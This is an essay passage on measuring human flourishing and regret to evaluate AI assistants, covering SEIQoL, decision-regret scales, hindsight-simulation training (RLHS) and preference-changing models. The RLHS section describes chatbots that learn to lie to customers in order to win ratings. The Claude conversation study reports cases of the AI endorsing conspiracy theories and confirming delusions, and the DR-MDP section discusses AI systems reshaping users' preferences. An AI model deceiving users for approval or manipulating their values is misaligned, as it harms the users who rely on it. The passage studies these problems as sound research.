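A fixed list may omit what a person cares about most. *Assessing the quality of life of the individual* (McGee, O'Boyle and colleagues, 1991) therefore introduced an interview called the SEIQoL, in which people choose the areas themselves. The researchers interviewed 42 healthy adults at a vaccination clinic. Each person named the five most important areas of their life, rated how each was going and then judged the overall quality of 30 hypothetical lives that differed in those areas. The researchers used regression to calculate how much each area had influenced each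 person's judgments. Among the 35 people who named health, its weight ranged from 3 to 59 out of 100.

When the researchers supplied the five areas instead, two participants gave almost identical ratings and got overall scores of 76.5 and 75.8, but emotional functioning had a weight of 44 out of 100 for one and 2 for the other. A 10-point fall in emotional functioning would therefore lower the first person's overall score by 4.4 points and the second's by 0.2. Scores based on areas participants chose had a correlation of 0.49 with scores based on supplied areas, though errors in both probably lowered that figure.

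Judging the hypothetical lives took about half an hour. *Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life (SEIQoL)* (O'Boyle, Browne and colleagues, 1995) describes a quicker method. The person names five areas of life, explains what each means and draws a bar on a scale from 0 to 100 to show how well it is going. The explanation matters because "golf" might mean exercise to one person and friendship to another. The person then adjusts five colored segments of a disk until their sizes show how important the areas are. The overall score is the sum of the five bar values, each multiplied by that area's share of the disk.

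Suppose the evening-course user gives friends 30% of the disk, learning 25% and three other areas the remaining 45%. During the course, their score for learning rises from 50 to 80, their score for friends falls from 70 to 50, and the other areas stay at 60. The overall score rises from 60.5 to 62. But after the course, the user misses their friends and changes the disk to 35% for friends and 20% for learning.

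| Weights | Score before the course | Score after the course |
|---|---|---|
| From before the course | 60.5 | 62 |
| From after the course | 61.5 | 60.5 |

The course counts as a gain under the old weights and a loss under the new ones. If the assistant used each date's own weights, it would record 60.5 both times and might conclude that nothing had happened. O'Boyle and colleagues warn users of the method to interpret the total alongside its levels and weights. For repeated interviews, they recommend letting the person name new areas each time and then going through the original ones again.

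People also may not be able to report their own weights accurately. Rohrer and Schmukle (2018), in *Individual Importance Weighting of Domain Satisfaction Ratings does Not Increase Validity*, analyzed data from 5,049 American adults who rated their satisfaction with ten domains and each domain's importance. Weighting the satisfaction ratings by importance didn't make the total a better predictor of life satisfaction.

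This may partly reflect how the survey measured importance. About 97% of respondents called their family life very or extremely important, so those answers varied little. Multiplying two imperfect answers can also add error, and the result depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers for each answer. If the evening-course user called purpose "somewhat important" and relationships "very important", the course would break even if importance were coded from 0 to 4, but would be a gain if it were coded from 1 to 5.

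The SEIQoL disk makes people divide a fixed amount of importance among areas of their lives, so they can't rate everything highly. That helps only if they know what matters to them, and Replication Index suggests they may not. Rohrer, Seifert and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Satisfaction With Different Domains of Life*, found that domains affect life satisfaction differently in different people, but couldn't explain why. Someone who thinks life satisfaction leaves out important things can also reject it as the standard for judging weights. Still, these results are a reason to put little trust in small differences between weighted totals. But an assistant could use the disk to learn which subjects to discuss with the user, since that doesn't require precise weights.

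### A profile with minimum levels

The assistant could also keep the scores separate. Benjamin and colleagues mention that the economist Amartya Sen at first opposed combining the things people can do and be into one index, though he later seems to have become more sympathetic to the idea. With separate scores, the user could set a minimum for each part of life. If the minimum for relationships were 6, the assistant would ask about the fall to 5, however much purpose had risen.

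Without a total, though, a profile often can't show whether a change was good overall. The change is clearly good or bad only when all the scores that change move in the same direction. If each score moved up or down at random, two scores would move in the same direction half the time, but six would do so only about 3% of the time. Real scores tend to move together more than that, but mixed results would still be common.

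Minimum levels are also somewhat crude. A fall in the relationships score from 10 to 6 wouldn't prompt a question, but a fall from 6 to 5 would, even if it was only random error. This is acceptable in a trigger for questions. For an assistant that only observes and asks, a profile with minimum levels seems the best of these options, because it can prompt a useful question without weighing the parts against each other. A training reward needs more than a profile, because the developer has to decide how much a gain in one part counts against a loss in another.

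### Whose list is it?

A critic can object that a flourishing scale imposes its creators' values. People score higher on VanderWeele's questions if they say they give up happiness now for greater happiness later, which not everyone regards as a virtue. In his paper, he also recommends policies that support marriage and religious communities. VanderWeele directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. A contributor from the program writes in a Global Faculty Initiative document that the Christian humanism of the philosopher Jacques Maritain partly motivated the program's approach.

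The motive doesn't make the list wrong, and people of many beliefs want health and good relationships. VanderWeele says in *Human flourishing and public health*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, that particular traditions will have further aspects of their own, such as spiritual well-being. Using a single number also involves a value judgment, since a developer who measures only mood has decided that nothing else counts. But the fact that nearly everyone wants something is a poor reason to score the few who don't. A monk who has given away his possessions shouldn't lose points for having no savings. Letting users remove, add and redefine areas answers most of this objection, but it would make their scores harder to compare with other people's.

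### How many questions will people answer?

Long questionnaires, like frequent prompts, can tire people. O'Boyle and colleagues ask interviewers to record whether the person seemed bored or fatigued, and they warn that the full SEIQoL may not suit people whose illness impairs their thinking or motivation. A user who wants help with a spreadsheet probably won't want to spend half an hour judging hypothetical lives.

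A shorter questionnaire asked less often would considerably reduce the burden. Twelve questions a month is 144 a year, the same number a user would answer in 24 days of experience sampling with six one-question prompts a day. An individualized measure can also be short. Margolis and colleagues had people list the six things they most wanted in life and rate the extent to which they had each one, then averaged the ratings. The assistant could also ask only about the parts of life that a decision is likely to affect, but it would then miss unexpected effects. For example, someone who enrolled in a course to gain a sense of purpose might not expect it to harm their friendships.

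### Scoring the model's conduct instead

Developers can score how a model behaves instead of questioning users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used 809 measures of behavior that experts or earlier research had linked to human flourishing. The researchers ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, six per measure for each model, and had a language model judge the transcripts. The models showed desirable behaviors in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting users' learning and skills.

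These scores describe how the models behaved in simulations, so they don't show whether any real user's life got better or worse. A model could get a perfect score for encouraging the evening-course user to work through problems alone, while the user's friendships declined for reasons that never came up in conversation. A low score is still a useful warning before release, when there are no users to ask. The benchmark also has a weighting problem, because Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the ranking of the models changed with how they weighted the measures.

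## The case for asking what a person regrets or later approves

A flourishing score can fall because of an evening course, a divorce or a hard winter, and the score alone doesn't show which. Regret, by contrast, is about a particular choice. People who say they wish they had chosen or been advised differently have usually lived with the consequences, and they judge the choice by what they care about.

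Regret can reveal problems that other measures miss. Suppose a user opens a video app at 11 p.m., planning to watch for five minutes, and stops at 1 a.m. The user chose every video, so decision utility looks high, and they might have reported a good mood if prompted at midnight. A developer who looked only at clicks and mood would count the evening as a success, but the next morning the user is short of sleep and wishes they had stopped at 11:05.

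Later approval can also identify help that was unwelcome at the time. A user who keeps asking whether a romantic interest is "probably just busy" may dislike an assistant's suggestion to ask the person directly, then be grateful for it a month later. An immediate rating would count against that advice. Later approval may not prove that the advice was good, since advice can change how a person judges it.

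### Regret and disappointment

A couple whose outdoor wedding is rained on after a dry forecast will be disappointed. If they had ignored a storm warning, they would probably feel regret as well. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of research on fertility decisions, describes regret as distress or remorse at the thought that a different decision would have turned out better. Unlike disappointment, regret involves a sense of responsibility or self-blame.

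The review also distinguishes two sources of regret: blaming oneself for deciding badly, and knowing that another choice would have turned out better. A person can have one without the other. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely may still regret the decision. Someone who turned down a job at a start-up that later made its employees rich knows the job would have paid better, but may think they decided sensibly.

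A person who regrets a choice can also blame the AI that advised them. An assistant should therefore ask users both whether they wish they had chosen differently and whether they wish the assistant had advised them differently. A user who ignored good advice would answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The second answer is more useful for judging the assistant.

### The Decision Regret Scale

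Jamie Brehaut and colleagues developed the Decision Regret Scale in 2003 for patients looking back on a medical decision. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* calls it the most widely used instrument for regret about health care decisions. People rate five statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

*More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* gives the scoring method. Each answer gets 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, with more points for more regret, and the score is the average of the five answers' points. The table applies this method to the invented user who took the evening course, and it slightly shortens the statements.

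| Statement | User's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Agree | 25 |
| I regret the choice | Disagree | 25 |
| I would make the same choice again | Agree | 25 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Disagree | 25 |
| The decision was wise | Agree | 25 |

The user scores 25 without expressing regret in any answer. *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* notes that the scale has no standard cut-off, but that researchers commonly treat any score above 0 as regret and any score above 25 as an important level of it. By the first convention, this user counts as regretting the course. Changing one answer from "agree" to "neither" would raise the score to 30, an important level of regret by the second convention, so for one person the five answers are more informative than the label.

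The scale can also pick up disappointment. A patient who had a rare complication might strongly agree that the choice did a lot of harm but fully stand by the decision in the other four answers, which would give a score of 20.

The evidence on the scale's reliability is mixed. *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* reports that the five answers were consistent with each other in the original validation (Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.80, where 1 is the maximum), but that the original researchers didn't test whether people give the same answers when asked again. An assistant would need that information to judge whether a rise in one user's score from 25 to 40 reflected a real change in regret. Consistency also varies between groups. Alpha was only 0.40 among the lung cancer patients in *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung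 Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*, which is too low to trust the total score.

In the original validation, regret correlated with overall quality of life at between −0.25 and −0.30, so it accounted for at most 9% of the variation in quality of life between patients. A user with no regrets about an assistant's advice could therefore still be doing badly. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the measure, because one decision is usually a small part of a life.

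### Why a rating before the outcome rewards false hope

Most ratings of AI systems come at the end of a conversation, before the user has acted on the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this teaches a system to raise people's hopes. They define the user's utility after a conversation that ends at time *k* as

*U* = Σ γ^*t* *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), summed from *t* = *k* to *k* + *N*,

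where *s*ₜ is the state of the world, *a*ₜ is what the user does, *r* is how good the result is for the user, and γ, a number below 1, gives later results less weight.

Nobody knows *U* when the conversation ends, so the user can only estimate it. Liang and colleagues call the utility the user expects the foresight value. The hindsight value is the utility expected under a model of the world that doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user more optimistic, but this raises the hindsight value only if it leads the user to a better choice.

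In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0, and the customer is 90% sure the chatbot is telling the truth.

| Chatbot's claim | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them has 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
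| Option A has 8K (false) | Buys A | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | −1 |

Training on the hindsight value rewards the truth, but training on the foresight value rewards the lie, which Liang and colleagues describe as an instance of Goodhart's law.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and some of them would hurt people, so reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) simulates them. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then generates what happens next, such as whether a television the customer bought meets their needs. An evaluator sees this outcome before choosing the better of two interactions, and the developer trains the chatbot on those choices.

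The simulator doesn't need to see the conversation, so the chatbot can't influence the simulated outcome by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues conclude that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulator makes mistakes. That is mostly right, but a high enough error rate would restore the incentive. If the simulator wrongly credited option A with 8K 20% of the time, the average reward for the false claim would be 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, still worse than honesty. If it made that mistake more than half the time, the average reward would be positive.

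They also prove that a longer simulated future brings the evaluator's choices closer to those of someone who could see all the consequences. When comparing two interactions, the error from stopping after *N* steps is at most γ^(*N*+1)/(1 − γ) times the range of *r*. With γ = 0.9 and a range of 1, this bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that evaluators respond to what actually happened, with some random error, so it doesn't cover people who talk themselves into liking a bad purchase.

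Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, using 10,000 training comparisons for each and a language model to play the customers and the evaluator. In the shopping task, true utility was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid if the purchase met the customer's requirement, −1 if it didn't, and 0 if the customer bought nothing. After training on immediate ratings, one small model had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. After training with hindsight, its rating was lower, at 0.41, but its true utility was higher, at 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small model also served as its own simulator.

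### Two hundred shoppers

The human study used 200 online participants and 10 shopping scenarios. In each scenario, 10 people used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 10 used one trained with hindsight. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and saw a list of products with hidden features. They could ask the chatbot about the required feature or the price, and it gave prepared answers. They then decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5.

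Next, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Liang and colleagues calculated a regret rate from the returns.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
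| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight-trained chatbot. The first rating did correlate with true utility among people who used that chatbot. But Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation among people who used the other one, presumably because those users were rating promises they couldn't check.

This is good evidence that ratings before and after an outcome can differ sharply, and that training can widen the gap. It is weaker evidence about advice on how to live. The researchers supplied the participants' goals, and a single fact settled whether a purchase had been a mistake. Nobody can tell a user whether an evening course "met the requirement" a minute after they enroll. The training outcomes were also simulated, and a simulator that can check a television's resolution may be poor at predicting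 how a course will affect a friendship. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more complicated chains of events will need other forms of simulation.

Returning a product is also a rough measure of regret. A buyer who trusted a false claim may return the television because it is disappointing, without thinking that they decided badly given what they had been told. This hardly matters for judging the chatbot, because the return still shows that the advice failed. But it would matter for an assistant trying to learn how that buyer makes decisions.

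The regret rate also misses people who bought nothing, because they learned nothing more after talking to the chatbot. A customer could leave content after the chatbot wrongly told them that no television had 8K. A chatbot that talked everyone out of buying would cause no returns, but its true utility would be 0, below the 0.43 that the hindsight-trained chatbot achieved.

### Regret in conversations with Claude

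Real conversations show a similar gap between approval at the time and later regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgments with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because they usually can't tell from a transcript what the user values or what happened afterwards.

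Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or gave fabricated information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

Sharma and colleagues checked whether users liked such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The ratings were therefore little help in identifying these conversations. Users may not have liked them because of the distortion, though, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

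When the transcript contained signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, approval ratings were well below average. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs. But approval was above average when there were signs that users had come to believe something false.

In the main sample, about 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270, showed a user acting against their own values. One group of users had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that the AI drafted or coached. Many said afterwards that the words didn't feel like their own or that they should have trusted their intuition. Regret works well as a measure for this kind of mistake because the user sees the reaction to the message and knows what they would rather have said.

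False beliefs were more common (0.048%, or roughly 720 conversations), but regret was a much less reliable sign of them. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed, then ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most said they still believed the theories. Someone who thinks the AI has exposed a plot against them has no reason to regret listening to it, so an assistant that asked only about regret would count some of its worst failures as successes.

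Both figures are probably too low. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could count regret only if the user came back to the same conversation and said so. Many people who regret a message will instead tell a friend or nobody.

Researchers can ask every participant about regret instead of relying on people to volunteer it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) measured regret over disclosing information to the AI as one of the outcomes of a randomized trial, in which 992 people were asked to discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. A rating of the advice would miss this regret. However, people may not learn within five days whether they said too much.

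### Approval that nobody has given yet

An assistant has to decide what to say before the user can regret or approve of it, so it can only predict the user's later view. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of prediction as a standard. The document, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the values and behavior the company wants Claude to have.

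Askell and colleagues apply the idea most clearly to dependence, accepting reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. But if they have said they want to improve their skills, Claude shouldn't assume that doing the work for them is in their interest. The user taking the evening course might be delighted every week with an assistant that solved the homework, and regret relying on it only at the exam.

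Askell and colleagues apply a related test for manipulation. They treat it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset the person if they found out. They also want Claude to help people reflect in ways those people would endorse, so the standard covers the process of reflection as well as its result.

What a person says later can differ from what they would endorse on reflection, because they may never reflect, or may do so when tired or angry. Relying on what they would endorse avoids these problems, but nobody can observe it directly, and an assistant free to guess it could guess in its own favor. Asking users later lets developers check those guesses. If an assistant predicted that 90% of users would approve of being refused homework answers and only 40% did, developers would need to explain the gap,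 even if some of those users were being unreasonable.

### How looking back distorts the answer

People who do answer may judge the choice unfairly because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result was partly luck. Suppose one treatment works for 90% of patients and another for 70%. If everyone takes the better one and regrets it when it fails, 10 patients in 100 will regret a good decision. Comparing regret across large groups would still identify the better treatment, because 30 in 100 would have regretted the other one. But an assistant that learned from one patient's regret could easily conclude that choosing the better treatment was a mistake.

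Hindsight bias makes a result seem more predictable than it was. A user who lost touch with a friend during the course may feel that anyone could have seen it coming, and blame themselves or the assistant for missing it. Askell and colleagues suggest that when a user whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have acted differently, Claude could truthfully point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Hindsight can also distort regret when it is used to score advice, so an assistant could save what the user knew and expected before deciding, then show them this note when asking about regret.

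The desire to justify past choices has the opposite effect. People often think better of an option after choosing it, and someone who has put 80 hours into a course has a motive to believe it was worthwhile. Liang and colleagues' shoppers had little to justify, since they had just chosen a product and could return it. Regret may therefore be harder to detect after large commitments, when a developer most needs to know about it.

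How much regret a user reports also depends on when they are asked. People tend to regret things they did more sharply soon afterwards, but regrets about things they never did tend to last longer. If an assistant talks a user out of taking a second course, the user may feel only relief after a month but wish ten years later that they had changed careers. Measuring regret after a month would therefore favour cautious advice. Asking again after a year would help, although even that may be too soon.

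Asking users later whether they regret a choice can't help when they never learn what they missed. A user who was never told about a cheaper course, or a scholarship they could have won, won't regret missing it. The assistant could tell the user about the missed option and then ask, but this may cause distress over something the user can no longer change. Telling them makes more sense when the option is still open or they will face a similar choice again. When the user never learns of the alternatives, someone else has to check whether the assistant left out a good option.

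When the user who took the evening course says they don't regret it, their answer would be more convincing if the assistant had saved a note of their hopes and worries beforehand. The note might say that they hoped to change jobs and would hate to lose touch with two friends. A month after the course, the assistant could show them the note and ask whether they would enroll again, and whether they wished it had said more about the evenings the course would take. A user who had forgotten their worry about the friends might change their answer.

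## Which of a person's judgements should count

The user who took the evening course said they felt gloomy in class, rated the course 8 afterwards and reported no regret a month later. All three answers may be honest, so an assistant that has to say whether the course was good for this user still needs to know whether to follow the user's feelings during the course, their memory of it or their later judgement.

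### Three claims to authority

The argument for the person living through an experience goes like this:

1. What makes an experience good or bad for someone is how it feels.
2. People report how something feels more accurately at the time than afterwards.
3. So when the reports differ, the ones given at the time show how good the experience was.

The research on memory supports premise 2. Premise 1 is hedonism, which the mountaineer who valued a grueling expedition would reject. The argument also has a gap, because a rating given in one class isn't a judgement of the whole course. The user reported a 4 on a particular evening, and a formula calculated a loss from 40 such evenings. A user who disputes the total isn't contradicting anything they reported in class.

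The argument for the person remembering is different:

1. Once an experience is over, a person keeps only the memory of it.
2. Only what a person keeps can affect how well their life goes.
3. So when memory and momentary reports differ, memory shows how good the experience was.

Premise 2 is too strong. The patient with amnesia who got a shock from the toaster had forgotten it by morning, but the shock still hurt when it happened. A weaker premise, that memories matter as well, fits Kahneman's later view that people want a life story they are satisfied with. But it doesn't justify giving memory priority over the record of how the moments felt.

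The later judge has the best claim of the three:

1. After living with a choice, a person knows more about its consequences.
2. They judge it by the values they had when they chose, or by better ones.
3. A better-informed judgment by those values is more likely to be right.
4. So the later judgment should prevail.

This works well for a television that turns out to lack 8K resolution. Hindsight and the wish to justify oneself can weaken premise 1, but premise 2 is the bigger problem because some choices change what a person loves or values. These are often the choices people most want advice on.

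### Being glad of a worse choice

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) argues that people sometimes shouldn't make a choice even if they correctly predict they'll be glad they made it. A writer deciding between working on a paper and going to a movie thinks, "If I work, I'll be glad I did," and concludes that they should work, which seems sound. A 14-year-old girl could reason the same way about having a baby, since if she conceives now, she will love her child and won't wish she had waited. Her prediction is correct, but she should still wait, because a child now would make her education and much else in her life harder.

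Harman argues that the mother's later gladness is not a mistake caused by love. The mother can see clearly that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the life that contains her child. But Harman rejects the principle that if you expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse at judging, you should have it now. The mother's preference is reasonable because she loves a particular child, and at 14 she doesn't love him yet.

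The girl would also be glad if she waited and had a different child later, so her gladness isn't a reason to prefer either option. Harman's example of Mary shows why the girl shouldn't just choose the option she would be more glad about. Mary has four children and is barely making ends meet, and a fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the fifth, she will find the thought of life without that child unbearable, while if she doesn't, she will be mildly glad to have been prudent. An assistant that compared how strongly Mary would approve of each choice would recommend having the fifth child, which is the worse choice.

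Harman still thinks "I'll be glad I did it" is usually good reasoning. The writer will be glad because working on the paper was the better choice. The inference fails when the person knows the gladness would come from something else, such as misleading evidence, attachment to someone, or an inability to identify with the person they would otherwise have become. So it matters why the evening-course user is glad. If the course led to a better job, their gladness is evidence that it was worthwhile, but if they met their partner there, they would be glad to have enrolled even if the teaching was dreadful.

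In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace makes the stronger claim that people who affirm without reservation a person or project at the center of their lives are also committed to affirming whatever was necessary for it to exist. On his view, the young mother can't wish, all things considered, that she had waited, although she can still believe that her decision was unjustified. The commitment extends to events that nobody should welcome, such as an injustice without which a couple would never have met. Some readers will find that hard to accept, and may think that someone can love a child and have no settled wish about the past.

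If Wallace is even roughly right, a lack of regret is weak evidence that a choice was good when the choice creates deep attachments. Suppose a choice is equally likely to have been good or bad, and 95% of people report no regret after a good one. If 90% also report none after a bad one, because they have become attached to the result, a report of no regret raises the probability that the choice was good from 50% to only 51%. If only 30% report none after a bad choice, as might happen with buying a television, the same report raises it to 76%.

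### When a choice changes what a person values

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that people can't properly imagine beforehand and that may also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Someone without children can't decide whether to have them by imagining parenthood, and can't simply rely on their present values if becoming a parent would change those values.

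One reply is to ask people who have already had the experience. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that their testimony can make a decision about motherhood rational even if the person deciding can't imagine what it is like. But she also discusses the worry that parents will mistake being glad that their children exist for evidence that parenthood was the better choice. An assistant that predicted a user's later approval from earlier users' approval would have the same problem.

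The difficulty is worse when somebody else causes the change. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge, a way of presenting options that steers people without removing any, is acceptable if the people nudged would judge themselves better off afterwards. Richard Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2022) discusses an objection by Paul and Sunstein, in which a government nudges someone who prefers to remain child-free into adopting. The new parent bonds with the child and is delighted to have been nudged. The nudge passes the test, but only because it changed the preferences of the person judging it.

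Requiring approval both before and after is an obvious repair, but Pettigrew thinks it fails too. A case in Bykvist's *Prudence for changing selves* (2006) shows how requiring a person's approval at different times can leave them without guidance. You will prefer being single if you marry, and being married if you stay single. Neither choice will have your approval afterwards, but you have to make one. Bykvist argues against counting how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it. That suggests asking how you would feel about being married if you were married, and about being single if you were single.

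*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) recommends choosing by a weighted average of the values of one's past, present and future selves, and compares a person to a collective whose members have different values. Suppose your present self rates a child-free life 7 and parenthood 4. As a parent you would rate parenthood 9, and if you remained child-free you would still rate that life 7. Leaving past selves aside, if your present self has weight *w* and your future self has weight 1 − *w*, a child-free life scores 7 and parenthood scores 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 5*w*. Parenthood therefore scores higher only if *w* is below 0.4.

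The averaging makes the disagreement explicit, but the answer depends on the weights. It also assumes that a future parent's 9 means more than a present self's 7, although the two may use the scale differently. And if future selves count just because they will exist, an adviser could justify an option by making the user extremely enthusiastic about it. The weights would have to reflect how each self came about.

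Bykvist's unhappy fiancé has to marry or stay single, but an assistant doesn't have to push for either. Requiring approval from both the earlier and the later self is therefore more reasonable for persuasion than for personal choice. The later self should also be asked whether they approve of the persuasion itself because, as Pettigrew notes, someone who wants to be the author of their own life may be glad of their choice but not glad that somebody nudged them into it.

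### When the assistant helps to make the judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), has five parts:

- a set of states of the world, *s*
- a set of cognitive states of the person, θ, which include preferences, beliefs and moods
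- a set of actions the AI can take, *a*
- a rule giving the probability of the next *s* and the next θ, given the current ones and the AI's action
- a reward function for each θ, written here as *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ), which gives the value that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to the AI's taking action *a* in state *s* and the world moving to *s*′.

Ordinary models of this kind have a single reward function, but in this one the same event can have several values, depending on which of the person's selves evaluates it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every self the person could become. They say a policy influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have without the AI's actions, whether or not the AI intends this. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every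 policy that is best under that objective influences the person.

In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. At each step, an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energized, or leave her alone, after which she is tired whatever her state before. When tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energized, she values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she applies these values even to times when she is tired. The table adds up the values over three steps, starting with Diana tired.

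| Whose values count | Always do nothing | Always nudge | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana at the start | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Do nothing |
| Diana at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Nudge |
| Diana at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Nudge |

The rows correspond roughly to following what a user wanted at the outset, adding up their momentary reports, and relying on what they endorse in retrospect. In every row, no mixture of nudging and doing nothing beats the better of the two policies on its own. Adding up momentary reports favors nudging only over three or more steps. Over two steps, nudging scores −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Diana's view at the end favors nudging even over a single step, because the nudge itself makes her approve of it.

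Many people will think the trainer should nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same numbers, in which an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he wants more. Someone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone must be relying on something other than the numbers, such as whether the AI told the truth or whether Bob would accept the way his mind had changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express a person's preferences about how the AI influences them.

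Always following the starting self can also trap a user in a view they would have outgrown, or in a life they dislike. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he later wants to stop. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him after he has become a poet and hates it.

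Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One relies on the judgements of the selves the person would have become without the AI. The assistant hasn't influenced those selves, but somebody has to estimate what they would think, and they may lack insights that the assistant's help would have provided. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Tired Diana loses 110 points whenever the trainer nudges her, so under this objective the trainer could never nudge her. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

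The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers. The examples prove that these objectives can fail, but they don't show how often real assistants would meet such cases. Still, they show that a user's later approval is not a sufficient test when the assistant has helped to change the user's mind. If the assistant had spent the term telling the evening-course user that gloomy evenings build character, the user's later approval would partly measure how persuasive the assistant had been.

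### What people say they would choose

A survey can test whether people want only to be happy or satisfied, though it can't show which self is right. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) questioned 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell students. The study used 13 hypothetical choices, though no group saw all of them. One was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 that allowed 6. Most respondents said which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. To check whether asking both questions affected the answers, the researchers asked some people only one.

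The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average. The table shows that the disagreements weren't random. The student figures leave out people who expected no difference in happiness.

| First option or second option | Expected to be happier with the first, chose the second | Expected to be happier with the second, chose the first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income (Denver) | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income (students) | 23% | 1% |
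| Following an interest or a practical career (students) | 35% | 3% |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare (students) | 12% | 5% |
| An apple or an orange (students) | 3% | 2% |

Whenever one option offered more money, people were more likely to choose it than to expect it to make them happier. Life satisfaction matched choices better than happiness did. In the Denver sample, 11% of answers about life satisfaction disagreed with the person's choice, compared with 17% for each of two questions about happiness.

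The students also said which option would be better for 11 other parts of life. Expected happiness was by far the strongest predictor of choice, followed by sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other 11 raised this only to 41%. But in the choice between pursuing an interest and a practical career, adding them raised it from 24% to 37%. Expected happiness is therefore least adequate as a guide to the kind of decision a user might most want help with.

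These results are good evidence that people knowingly give up some happiness for other things. Only 7% of the students said any such choices they had made were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them. Asking each student both questions may have exaggerated the gap, since the average difference was about a third smaller when separate groups answered each question. The choices were also hypothetical, and a student who picked the lucrative job might not take it in real life.

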